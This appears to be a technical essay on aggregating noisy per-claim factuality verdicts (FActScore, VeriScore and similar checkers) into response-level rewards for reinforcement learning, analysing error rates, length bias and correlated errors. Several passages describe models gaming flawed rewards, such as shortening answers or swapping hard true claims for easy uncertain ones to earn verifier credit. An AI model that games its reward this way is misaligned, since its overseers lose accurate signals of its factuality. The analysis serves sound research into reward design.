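# Aggregating noisy per-claim verdicts into response-level factuality rewards

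## How a response becomes a factuality reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a numerical score called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the right answer is a number or a name, the reward is easy to compute by comparing the answer with the known solution. A biography has no known solution to compare against, and it contains dozens of statements, with true and false ones often in the same sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

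For text like this, the reward has to come from an automatic checker. The checker breaks the response into claims, looks up evidence for each one and gives each a verdict. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the verdicts on one response into the single number used as the reward in training. Checkers make mistakes, and the rule determines how much those mistakes and the length of the answer affect the reward, so two rules applied to the same verdicts can push a model in opposite directions.

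### From text to verdicts

A language model first extracts the claims from the response, where a claim is a single checkable statement and n is the number of claims. A search engine or a fixed collection of documents then supplies evidence for each claim. A verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with its evidence and returns "supported" or "not supported". S is the number of claims the verifier judges supported.

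Min and colleagues established the basic method with FActScore, which splits biographies into short one-fact statements and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead and adds two steps after extraction, one to resolve vague references and one to drop claims not worth checking. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) extract only claims that somebody could in principle verify, use the neighbouring sentences to fill in names and dates, and send each claim to Google as a search query. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still scores long answers with VeriScore's three stages, now with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

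The count n depends a good deal on the extractor as well as on the response. Song and colleagues report a case in which SAFE extracted four overlapping claims about a single museum: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Essentially one statement therefore received four supported verdicts. When Min and colleagues had people revise the facts that a model had extracted, the revisers split 18% of them and merged 34%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a reproduction study of five training methods, ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half. An error model that covers only the verdicts leaves out this noise in extraction.

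In VeriScore, a verdict of "not supported" usually means that the search turned up too little evidence to settle the claim. Song and colleagues had three annotators label 320 claims by hand against the search results. The annotators marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as undecided. Because contradiction was so rare, VeriScore merges it with the undecided cases. The choice of evidence also matters a lot. When Amatya and colleagues re-checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the open web, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for every model that answered at length.

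### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A verifier can accept a false claim, and it can reject a true one. The false-support rate, a, is the probability that a false claim gets the verdict "supported". The false-refute rate, b, is the probability that a true claim gets "not supported". Suppose a share p of the claims in a response is true. The verifier then accepts, on average, the share

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b.

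J is the share of the difference between true and false claims that the verdicts preserve. A perfect verifier has J = 1, while one that flips a coin for every claim has a = b = 0.5 and therefore J = 0.

A hypothetical strict verifier accepts 5% of false claims (a = 0.05) and rejects 30% of true ones (b = 0.30). A lenient one has the rates swapped, with a = 0.30 and b = 0.05. J is 0.65 for both. If 90% of the claims in one response are true and 70% in another, the true shares differ by 0.20, but the accepted shares differ on average by 0.13 with either verifier.

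Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 82.5% for both verifiers on a test set where half the claims are true. On a set where 90% of the claims are true, the strict verifier's accuracy drops to 72.5% and the lenient one's rises to 92.5%, although neither verifier has changed. Because accuracy depends on the test set as well as the verifier, predicting a verifier's effect on a reward requires a and b.

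A checker can closely match human annotators on a model's average score while misjudging many individual claims. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic checker, but this is the difference between the average FActScore the checker assigns to a model and the one human annotators assign, and wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel in an average. For ChatGPT's biographies, their best-matching checker, which combined a small LLaMA model with a second, retrieval-based test, gave a score of 58.7 where humans gave 58.3. Yet its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for flagging unsupported facts was only 70.5 out of 100. Another checker, built on ChatGPT with retrieval, did better on individual facts, with an F1 of 80.2, but its average score of 65.1 was further from the human score.

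These published numbers are enough to estimate a and b roughly. Humans found 41.7% of the facts unsupported, and the ChatGPT-based checker flagged 34.9%. Its F1 of 0.802 means that the two sets overlap in 0.802 × (0.417 + 0.349)/2, or about 31% of all facts. So the checker missed about 11 points of the 41.7, which makes a about 0.26, and wrongly flagged about 4 points of the 58.3 that humans supported, which makes b about 0.07. The same steps for the LLaMA-based checker give about 0.30 and 0.21. Roughly a quarter of the LLaMA-based checker's verdicts on these biographies were therefore wrong, even though its average was within half a point of the human one. The second decimal of these estimates is unreliable because the calculation treats FActScore as a share of all facts pooled together, when it is an average over responses.

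The ChatGPT-based checker is therefore similar to the lenient verifier. Min and colleagues also report that most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts.

### Error rates from a human audit

VeriScore errs in the other direction. Amatya and colleagues drew 300 claims from the answers of six models, 200 from biographies and 100 from answers to general fact-seeking instructions. Two of the authors labelled the claims independently. They could see the prompt, the surrounding sentences and the search results, but not the automatic labels. VeriScore agreed with them on 84% of the claims to which both gave the same label. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

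Setting a = 0.03 and b = 0.35 directly from the audit would be wrong, because the audit's percentages measure how often claims with a given verdict are true or false, while a and b measure how often true or false claims receive a given verdict. Converting between them also requires the share of claims that the verifier accepts.

Consider a verifier that accepts 350 of 1,000 claims, where 3% of the accepted claims are false and 35% of the rejected claims are true. It accepts about 10.5 false claims and rejects about 227.5 true ones. The 1,000 claims include about 433 false claims and 567 true ones, so the false-support rate is 10.5/433, or 0.02, and the false-refute rate is 227.5/567, or 0.40. If the verifier accepts 62% of the claims, with the same 3% and 35%, the rates are 0.07 and 0.18.

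The 35% and 62% are the average precision per response that Amatya and colleagues measured for their untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on biographies and on general instructions. This average gives a response with two claims the same weight as one with fifty, and it counts a response with no claims as zero. The pooled share of accepted claims fits a claim-level conversion better. VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 of the model's 27.6 claims per biography, or 43%, and 19.9 of its 29.4 claims per response to general instructions, or 68%.

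| Share of claims accepted | Where the share comes from | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | biographies, average per response | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 43% | biographies, all claims pooled | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 62% | general instructions, average per response | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 68% | general instructions, all claims pooled | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

In every row, b is well above a, and on biographies it is about ten times a or more. The strict verifier's values, a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, fall within the range. I would not rely on any single row, though, for several reasons given in the audit's appendix.

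The conversion applies the same 97% and 65% to both kinds of prompt. If a and b were fixed for the verifier, those percentages would change with the share of true claims, so the rows cannot all describe one verifier with constant error rates. Either VeriScore behaves differently on biographies than on general instructions, or the pooled percentages fit neither kind of prompt exactly. The audit is too small to determine which.

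The small sample also makes the individual rates imprecise. Both annotators gave the same label to 203 claims. The published shares imply that VeriScore had accepted about 120 of these and rejected about 80, so the 3% comes from about four claims and the 35% from about 28. Given sampling error alone, the 65% could be anywhere from about 55% to 75%, which moves b from 0.46 to 0.32 in the first row of the table.

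The choice of claims may also affect these percentages. The annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims that both had labelled, and the conversion leaves out the rest, which are presumably the hard ones. Amatya and colleagues also balanced the sample so that it had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones. Balancing over verdicts doesn't distort percentages calculated separately for accepted and rejected claims, but it does mean that the 84% is not VeriScore's accuracy on ordinary output. Balancing over relevance could matter more, because only about one in eight of the claims that VeriScore accepted in the untrained model's biographies was irrelevant to the prompt, compared with half in the audit. Irrelevant claims tend to be generic (garden designers consider the climate, for instance) and easy to support, so the 97% may make the verifier look slightly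 better than it is.

In this audit, "true" means that the search results support the claim. The annotators were not allowed to use their own knowledge or search further, and Amatya and colleagues counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. If the verifier rejects a correct claim about an obscure person that the search results don't support, the audit therefore counts the rejection as correct. b would be higher if claims were judged by whether they are actually true. How much higher depends on how obscure the topics are, and nobody has measured it for the systems that train on these verdicts.

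### One pair of responses

Suppose a model answers the same prompt twice. Response A has 10 claims, 9 of them true. Response B has 40 claims, 28 of them true. A perfect verifier checks both, so S is the number of true claims, and three common rules score them. The precision ratio is S/n. The supported count is S. F1-at-K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is S/K capped at 1 and K is a preset number of claims. K = 20 is the value Amatya and colleagues fixed for biographies.

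| | Response A | Response B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims (n) | 10 | 40 | |
| True claims | 9 | 28 | |
| False claims | 1 | 12 | |
| Precision ratio, S/n | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Supported count, S | 9 | 28 | B |
| F1-at-20 | 0.60 | 0.82 | B |

B has a higher F1 than A because it has more than 20 supported claims and so gets full recall, while A has only 9 and a recall of 9/20 = 0.45. B's twelve false claims lower its precision, but under this rule its higher recall outweighs that.

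So the rules rank A and B differently even when every verdict is correct. Which ranking is right depends on the reader. Someone who will repeat the answer without checking it is better off with A. Someone collecting leads to follow up may prefer B, which has three times as many true claims but also twelve false ones that aren't marked as false. The choice of aggregation rule favors one of these readers, and a model trained on the resulting reward will learn to write for that reader.

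### From the reward to the update

Many earlier attempts to train for factuality scored finished responses offline, paired better ones with worse ones, and trained on the fixed pairs. Checking responses during training requires a fast checker, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response. They cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and model calls in parallel, and trained on a reward that adds terms for detail and relevance to a precision ratio. Their checker uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to both extract and judge claims. Different teams run VeriScore on different models, so the error rates from the audit may not apply to this checker.

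The training algorithm in that work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt with one another. The trainer samples a group of N responses, computes a reward r for each, and subtracts the group's mean:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N)/N.

The result is the advantage of response i. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The original GRPO, introduced by Zhihong Shao and colleagues in 2024, also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Chen and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division.

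If A and B are the whole group, the mean precision ratio is 0.80, so A gets an advantage of +0.10 and B gets −0.10. Under the supported count, the mean is 18.5 and the advantages are −9.5 for A and +9.5 for B. Under F1-at-20, they are −0.11 and +0.11. Dividing by the standard deviation turns each advantage into +1 or −1, which preserves only their order in a group of two. In larger groups, the division keeps the relative spacing of the rewards but removes their scale. With or without this division, the advantages in a group sum to zero, and a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward provides no training signal.

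Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response then receives the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this for any reward that arrives only at the end of the response. With no earlier rewards, the total reward following any token is the final reward, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean at every position. The paper's experiments use school mathematics problems, but the proof does not depend on the task.

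Under the supported count, B has the positive advantage, so the update raises the probability of its 12 false claims as strongly as that of its 28 true ones. Under the precision ratio, B's advantage is negative, so the update makes its 28 true claims less likely along with the false ones, and makes A's one false claim more likely. This can happen even if the verifier judged every claim correctly, because the rule combines the verdicts into one number and the update doesn't use them separately. A model can still learn to drop a particular false claim, but only through other sampled responses that omit it and score better as a result.

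## How verdict noise changes with the length of a response

Wrong verdicts shift a reward's average. With the strict verifier, for example, response A's precision ratio averages 0.635 instead of 0.90. Wrong verdicts also make the reward vary randomly around that average, because the verifier may happen to reject one true claim in a response or five. The amount of random variation depends on the number of claims and on whether the verifier's errors on them are related.

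### Independent errors

Take a response with n claims, m of them true, and suppose that an error on one claim makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. A true claim adds 1 to S with probability 1 − b and 0 otherwise, so its verdict has a variance of b(1 − b). A false claim adds 1 with probability a, which gives a variance of a(1 − a). Variances of independent quantities add up:

Var(S) = m·b(1 − b) + (n − m)·a(1 − a).

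If the share of true claims stays the same as the response grows, each claim adds the same variance v on average. For a response with n claims, the supported count S then has standard deviation √(nv), and the precision ratio S/n has standard deviation √(v/n). A response with four times as many claims therefore has twice the noise in its count and half the noise in its ratio.

With the strict verifier, the variance of S is 9 × 0.21 + 1 × 0.0475 = 1.94 for response A and 28 × 0.21 + 12 × 0.0475 = 6.45 for response B, so the standard deviations are 1.4 and 2.5 claims. Dividing by the number of claims in each response, 10 and 40, gives a standard deviation of the precision ratio of 0.14 for A and 0.06 for B. The lenient verifier has the same J, but its standard deviations are 0.08 for A and 0.05 for B. They are lower because most claims in both responses are true, and the strict verifier makes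 most of its errors on true claims.

Running the verifier a second time would not average away this noise. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when a language model rates the same item ten times on VerifyBench, a benchmark in which a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect, the ten ratings carry only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A judge that gets an item wrong usually gets it wrong again. The variance formula therefore mainly describes chance variation across claims of similar difficulty, and only to a small extent chance variation across repeated runs.

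### How often the verifier ranks A and B wrongly

The strict verifier's average scores are 0.635 for A and 0.505 for B, a gap of 0.13. Combining the noise in both scores gives the gap a standard deviation of √(0.139² + 0.064²) = 0.153. If the gap follows a normal distribution, it has about a 20% chance of falling below zero, in which case the update pushes the model toward B even though A has the higher true precision. Enumerating the possible counts gives nearly the same result, with B scoring higher in about 18% of cases and tying with A in another 4%.

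The lenient verifier reverses the pair only about 8% of the time. J sets the average gap, but it doesn't determine how often a verifier ranks the pair correctly.

Published estimates of a for VeriScore differ enough to matter here. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers against labelled claims and found that VeriScore accepted 55% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 50% on another. The audit by Amatya and colleagues implies a rate below 10%. The two tests used different claims and possibly different underlying models, so both figures could be right. With a = 0.55, though, J could not exceed 0.45 even if the verifier never rejected a true claim. The average gap between A and B would then be at most 0.09, and the verifier would put them in the wrong order at least 9% of the time.

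Verdict noise hardly ever changes which response in this pair has the higher count of supported claims. Under the strict verifier, the expected count is 20.2 for B and 6.35 for A, and the noise in the difference is only 2.9 claims. B scores higher because it is longer, and noise matters for a count only when the responses have similar numbers of claims.

### Errors that occur together

Independence is the assumption that makes long responses look reliable. Suppose instead that any two verdicts in a response have a correlation r, meaning that when the verifier is too harsh on one claim it tends to be too harsh on the others. The variance of S then includes n terms of size v and also n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair of claims. Dividing by n² gives

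Var(S/n) = (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this approaches rv and not zero. A response with hundreds of claims keeps the noise that its claims share.

The same formula gives an effective number of claims, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information. With r = 0.1, 10 claims are equivalent to about 5 independent ones, 40 claims to about 8, and 100 claims to about 9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, however long the response is.

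The factor 1 + (n − 1)r comes from survey statistics, where it is called the design effect. It measures how much precision a sample loses because its members come in clusters, such as neighbours on one street. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers that label several texts by the same person, since a classifier may handle one person's writing style better than another's. Claims from one response also form a cluster.

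The effect on rankings is large. Suppose the strict verifier checks two responses of equal length, one with 80% true claims and the other with 70%. The table gives the probability that the worse response scores higher, using the normal approximation and assuming that errors in the two responses are independent.

| Claims in each response | Independent errors | r = 0.1 within a response |
|---|---|---|
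| 10 | 36% | 40% |
| 40 | 24% | 37% |
| 160 | 8% | 36% |

If verdict errors are independent, comparing two responses becomes much more reliable as the responses get longer. If the errors within a response have a correlation of only 0.1, sixteen times as many claims reduce the comparison's error rate from 40% to 36%. For the original pair, this correlation raises the noise from 0.14 to 0.19 for A and from 0.06 to 0.14 for B, so B loses most of the advantage it had from its length. The probability of a wrong ranking rises from 20% to 29%.

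Verdict errors that shift the scores of two responses to the same prompt equally don't change the difference between those scores, so correlation between errors across responses has a different effect from correlation within a response.

### Why claims in one response share errors

Claims about the same subject often lead the checker to the same pages. Zheng and colleagues found that 23.5% to 66.5% of the links that search returned for each response were repeats in checkers that process claims one at a time. If one of those pages is outdated or about a different person, it can cause errors in several verdicts. Zheng and colleagues' checker, EAVer, groups related claims, searches once for the group and reuses a short summary of the evidence. This cuts repeated links to 0.3%, but one bad summary can cause errors in every verdict in the group.

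FActScore checks a whole biography against a single Wikipedia page. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director, so FActScore rejects the claim, even though the film's page supports it. Other claims about his films can fail for the same reason. On 786 facts, FActScore agreed 70% of the time with annotators who had full internet access. Zhao and colleagues built a checker that searches Google when the Wikipedia page doesn't support a claim, and it agreed with the annotators 89% of the time.

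Evidence that is close to the topic but does not settle the claim also causes wrong verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested a single-pass verifier on Wikipedia claims that human annotators had labelled "not enough information". For 26 of these claims, the evidence store held the sentences that settle a related claim, and the verifier got 15 wrong. For 39 others, the store held nothing on the subject, and the verifier got one wrong. This matters for long responses because a long answer about one person consists almost entirely of related claims. Some of the 15 wrong verdicts may have been "refuted", which a two-way verdict would merge with "not supported", so the rate of false support could be lower than 15 in 26.

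A single wrong premise can also decide many verdicts. Amatya and colleagues give the example of a request for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa. The response suggests the user may mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and then describes her. If the extractor takes "she" in that description to mean Kiri, the search results support the claims, but if it takes "she" to mean Rangi, the same sentences produce a run of unsupported claims.

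Near-duplicate claims are the extreme case. VeriScore extracted the claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a community leader" and "an community leader" from one response, and accepted both. Judging two such claims is almost the same as asking the verifier one question twice, so the correlations for repeated ratings on VerifyBench, between 0.50 and 0.93, are a better guide to duplicates than 0.1.

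Some responses are harder to check throughout. Song and colleagues observed that claims outside biographies tend to be long and complex, and that VeriScore is likely to mark such claims as inconclusive. A response full of them has a higher b on every claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster checker that extracts and judges claims in a single step. Its first author noted that the retrieved evidence was often noisy, especially when the response contained few or vague factual claims. Short responses would then have fewer verdicts to average over and also higher error rates, and the formulas above leave out the higher error rates.

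### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured the correlation between verdict errors on claims from the same response. The calculations use r = 0.1 as an illustration, and the true value could be lower or considerably higher.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers from a small language model for each of about 25,000 mathematics prompts, scored them with rule-based verifiers, and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between the errors on answers to the same prompt. Eight answers therefore carried as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers that differed only in how they wrote a unit, and 0.69 for answers containing square roots. These correlations are between responses to one prompt, not between claims in one response, because each short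 mathematical answer has a single verdict. They also pool easy and hard prompts, which produces some correlation even if the errors are independent for any given prompt.

Zhao and colleagues marked each fact in GPT-4o's biographies as supported or not, in order, and computed how strongly each mark predicted later ones. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero beyond that. If verdict errors followed this pattern, 40 claims would be worth about 33 independent ones, not 8. But the marks mix the writer's errors with the checker's. The calculation also subtracts each response's own average, which removes any error shared by the whole response, and shared error is the part of the noise that doesn't average out as claims are added.

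Audits of checkers could settle the question if they sampled several claims per response and reported how the errors cluster. Amatya and colleagues drew at most one claim from each response, which keeps the sampled claims nearly independent but makes it impossible to measure correlation within a response. The human check of VeriFastScore covered 401 claims from 21 responses and found verdict errors on 8.5% of the claims. Three quarters of those errors were false support. This design allows an estimate of the within-response correlation r, but clustering also makes the measured error rate less certain. With r = 0.1, the 401 claims would provide about as much information as 143 independent ones, and the uncertainty around the 8.5% would be about 1.7 times as wide as a calculation that assumes independence would give.

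### Noise in the list of claims

All of this assumes a fixed list of claims, but in the repeated runs by Amatya and colleagues the extractor often returned a different list the second time. There is also no correct list to aim for. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of the statement that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It splits naturally into two claims, one per state, but an extractor could also add "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists".

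A single choice about how to split a claim changes the precision ratio less in a longer response. Suppose every verdict is correct, but the extractor splits one false claim into two. A's ratio falls from 9/10 (0.90) to 9/11 (0.82), while B's falls from 28/40 (0.70) to 28/41 (0.68).

The score of a very short response can depend entirely on whether the extractor finds any claims in it. Amatya and colleagues trained one model with FAITH, a general factuality method whose reward and training data are built around short questions, and the model answered most long-form prompts with a word or a sentence. Its average precision on general instructions was 0.101 when responses with no extracted claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when those responses were excluded.

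Counts have the opposite problem. If the number of extracted claims varies from run to run while the mix of true and false claims stays the same, the variance of S becomes

Var(S) = n̄·v + q²·Var(n),

where n̄ is the average number of claims and q = a + Jp is the share that the verifier accepts. An extractor that sometimes splits sentences finely and sometimes coarsely will vary by a percentage of the total, so the standard deviation of n grows in proportion to the length. Suppose it is 10%. With the strict verifier, the noise in B's count then rises from 2.5 to about 3.2 claims. For responses with B's mix of true and false claims, extraction becomes a larger source of noise in the count than the verdicts once the response has more than about 63 claims. The 10% is hypothetical, since Amatya and colleagues report how often the lists differ but not by how much n varies.

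Amatya and colleagues give one figure for all the sources of scoring noise together. Evaluating one model twice on 64 prompts changed its average F1-at-100 by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +5.0. If the interval describes differences between two scorings of the same responses, a single scoring of one response has a standard deviation of about 10 points. That is within the range of the verdict noise calculated for A and B, although F1-at-100 is not a precision ratio. The interval also contained the 2.7-point improvement they first measured for a trained model over its base model. They confirmed the improvement only after scoring both models in the same session with the same search results.

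### Picking the best-scoring response

The effect of verdict noise on training depends on whether the method averages over responses or selects among them. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved that random reward noise with a mean of zero leaves the average update unchanged in REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The extra variance from the noise shrinks as the number of sampled responses grows. A procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring sample doesn't get this benefit, because it favors responses whose scores the noise raised. Averaging doesn't remove the systematic part of verdict errors.

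The highest- and lowest-scoring responses are mostly short, since short responses have the noisiest ratios. Many offline methods select these extremes. *FLAME* (2024) pairs the highest-scoring of four responses with the lowest-scoring one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) does the same with 32 responses, scored by the share of sentences without hallucinations. Consider a pool of 32 responses, half with 10 claims and half with 40, where 90% of the claims in each response are true. The strict verifier gives them all the same score on average. Yet the highest-scoring response is short about nine times out of ten, and so is the lowest-scoring one. The expected gap between their scores is nearly 0.5, although they are equally accurate. In a pool of two short and two long responses, a short one scores highest about 60% of the time.

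Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer the response with luckier verdicts. A method that keeps only the winning response, for instance as an example to imitate, also teaches the model to write short answers.

Short answers can also score higher because they really are more accurate. Zhao and colleagues measured a precision of 94.5% in GPT-4o's biographies when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500. But this four-point difference is small next to the strict verifier's noise of 14 points on a ten-claim response.

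Chen and colleagues noticed that the more factual response in a pair tended to be shorter because it left out false statements, and that offline training exploited this, making answers much shorter. For their offline baseline, they therefore considered only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, chose the one with the widest margin in precision, and required that margin to exceed 0.1. This keeps short responses from being paired with long ones, but chance can still produce a large enough margin between equally accurate responses. With the strict verifier, the measured precision of two responses with 10 claims each, 90% of them true, differs by more than 0.1 about 44% of the time. With 40 claims each, this still happens about 25% of the time.

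Training on all pairs of responses, instead of only the best and worst, avoids the bias toward extreme scores but adds more noisy labels, because the order of many pairs is close to random. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) compares every two responses to a prompt and prefers the one with the higher score, however small the difference. In FLAME's tests, using all pairs gave no obvious gain in factuality over using only the best and worst, and the trained model followed instructions slightly less well.

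Preferred responses aren't always shorter. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a method that builds preference pairs based on how consistently claims recur across samples. The preferred responses were generally shorter with Phi-3 and longer with Llama 3. When the researchers rebalanced the lengths, the models made more claims but with lower factual precision.

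## When verdict errors cancel in the advantage and when they bias it

GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so verdict errors bias the update when they consistently favor one kind of response, such as long ones. Whether they do depends on both the verifier and the aggregation rule.

### A straight-line test for bias

Call the reward that a perfect verifier would give a response its clean reward. The observed reward also depends on which verdicts happen to be wrong, and the expected observed reward is the average over those accidents. The errors cause no bias if every response in the group satisfies

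expected observed reward = c × clean reward + d

with the same c and d, and with c above zero. On a plot against the clean reward, the expected observed rewards then lie on one rising straight line. The group's mean also contains d, so subtracting the mean leaves

expected advantage = c × (clean reward − mean clean reward of the group).

This is the clean advantage multiplied by c. The errors change the size of the average update but not its direction. If c or d differs between responses in the group, the direction can change too.

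In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze verifier errors for rewards of 0 or 1, such as marks for mathematics answers. If the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability a and rejects each right one with probability b, the expected observed reward is J times the clean reward plus a, where J = 1 − a − b. They prove that subtracting the group mean preserves the direction of the expected update. In a group of N responses, the subtraction also scales the update by 1 − 1/N, because each response's own reward is part of the mean.

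Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the scale c, so changing every reward in a group from r to cr + d leaves the advantages unchanged. If a and b are known, subtracting a from each observed reward and dividing by J gives an unbiased estimate of the clean reward. Cai and colleagues point out that this correction also has the form cr + d, so standardising within the group gives the same advantages with or without it. They therefore leave out the division by the group's standard deviation when they use corrected rewards.

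That cancellation is exact only when the errors apply the same linear function to every reward a group actually receives. Random verdict errors don't do this, because they affect some responses and not others. Subtracting the group mean still gives the right advantage on average, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation may not, because the standard deviation also varies with the errors.

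The scale c can matter even when the direction is right, because many trainers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and verdict errors don't shrink that penalty. With J = 0.65 and no standardisation, the reward has 65% of its clean strength, so the trained model stays closer to its starting point.

### Precision, counts and logarithms

The expected precision, a + Jp, doesn't depend on the number of claims. So c = J and d = a for responses of any length, and the precision ratio passes the test.

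The supported count fails it. A response with n claims, m of them true, has an expected count of

m(1 − b) + (n − m)a = J·m + a·n.

J·m is the clean count, rescaled. The term a·n depends on length and cancels only if all responses in the group have the same number of claims. The table shows both rules for the example pair, with A and B as the whole group.

| Rule | Verifier | Expected reward, A | Expected reward, B | Expected advantage of A |
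|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision ratio | perfect | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Precision ratio | strict | 0.635 | 0.505 | +0.065 |
| Precision ratio | lenient | 0.885 | 0.755 | +0.065 |
| Supported count | perfect | 9 | 28 | −9.5 |
| Supported count | strict | 6.35 | 20.2 | −6.9 |
| Supported count | lenient | 8.85 | 30.2 | −10.7 |

Under the precision ratio, the strict and lenient verifiers give the same expected advantages, 65% of the clean ones. Under the count, their expected advantages differ, even though the two verifiers have the same J. Rescaling alone would give B an advantage of 6.2. The length term adds 0.75 with the strict verifier and 4.5 with the lenient one, so about 42% of B's advantage under the lenient verifier comes from B having more claims for the verifier to accept by mistake.

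The length term can also give a higher expected count to a response with fewer true claims. With the lenient verifier, a response with one fewer true claim scores higher if it has at least three more claims in total. With the strict verifier, it needs at least 14 more.

Correcting the observed count is useful, unlike correcting precision. Subtracting a·n from the count leaves J·m on average, which is the clean count on a smaller scale. Because a·n differs between responses, the subtraction changes the advantages, and the change remains after standardisation. The correction requires only an estimate of a, but published estimates for VeriScore range from below 0.10 to 0.55. An estimate that is too high reverses the bias and penalises longer responses.

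Rules with a logarithm distort the advantage differently. For large counts, the logarithm of J·m is close to log J + log m, so the loss of signal becomes a constant, log J, which subtracting the group mean removes. The gap between A and B in log(1+S) is 1.06 with a perfect verifier, about 1.07 with the strict one and about 1.15 with the lenient one, while the gap in precision falls from 0.20 to 0.13 with either noisy verifier.

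A reward that adds a precision ratio and a logarithmic detail bonus therefore puts more relative weight on detail as the verifier gets worse. For example, if the reward is the precision ratio plus 0.15 × log(1+S), A scores 0.04 higher than B with a perfect verifier. On average, B scores 0.03 higher with the strict verifier and 0.04 higher with the lenient one. A bonus weight tuned with one verifier may produce longer and less accurate answers with another.

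Verdict noise also lowers the expected logarithm, because a downward error reduces the logarithm more than an upward error of the same size increases it. This reduction is larger for short responses, but with the strict verifier it is only about 0.02 for A and less than 0.01 for B.

### Claims that are easier to verify

Everything so far assumes that a and b are the same for all claims. In practice, an artist's birth date is easier to confirm than their influence on a later artist, and VeriScore tends to mark long, complex claims as inconclusive. If b depends on the type of claim, c and d vary with the mix of claims in each response, and even the precision ratio fails the test.

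Suppose the verifier rejects 10% of true claims of an easy type and 50% of true claims of a hard type. One response makes 20 easy claims and another makes 10 easy and 10 hard claims, all of them true. Their expected precision under the verifier's verdicts is 0.90 and 0.70. This gap of 0.20 comes entirely from verifier error, and it is larger than the 0.13 gap between A and B under the strict verifier.

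A hard claim that is certainly true has a 50% chance of being accepted. An easy claim is accepted more often than that if it is more than 53% likely to be true. So a model can gain reward by replacing a hard claim that it knows is true with an easy one, such as a date, that it is unsure of.

Cai and colleagues give the general form of this bias. When errors depend on something other than correctness, the expected update gains an extra term, the covariance between the error and the gradient that makes the response more likely. If responses with some feature get mistakenly favorable verdicts more often than others of equal quality, training produces more of that feature. This can happen with a type of claim or a manner of phrasing, even if the trainer didn't intend or notice it.

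### Where errors average out

Verdict errors can average out over the claims in a response, the responses in a group, and the steps of training.

| Level | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in one response | independent errors on separate claims | errors that the whole response shares |
| Responses in one group | a shift common to all responses, and noise that differs between them | credit for a false claim that only some responses contain |
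| Training steps | errors that fall differently on each new prompt | errors that follow a fixed pattern |

Averaging over the claims in a response reduces noise in ratio rewards, but less so when the errors are correlated. Subtracting the group mean removes any shift that all responses share, but it doesn't restore gaps that the errors have shrunk. For example, if the search for one prompt returns a page about a different person with the same name, the verifier may reject 60% of the true claims in every response instead of 30%. With a at 0.05, J then drops from 0.65 to 0.35. The expected precision ratios stay in the right order, but the gaps between them are about half as large, so noise can reverse them more easily.

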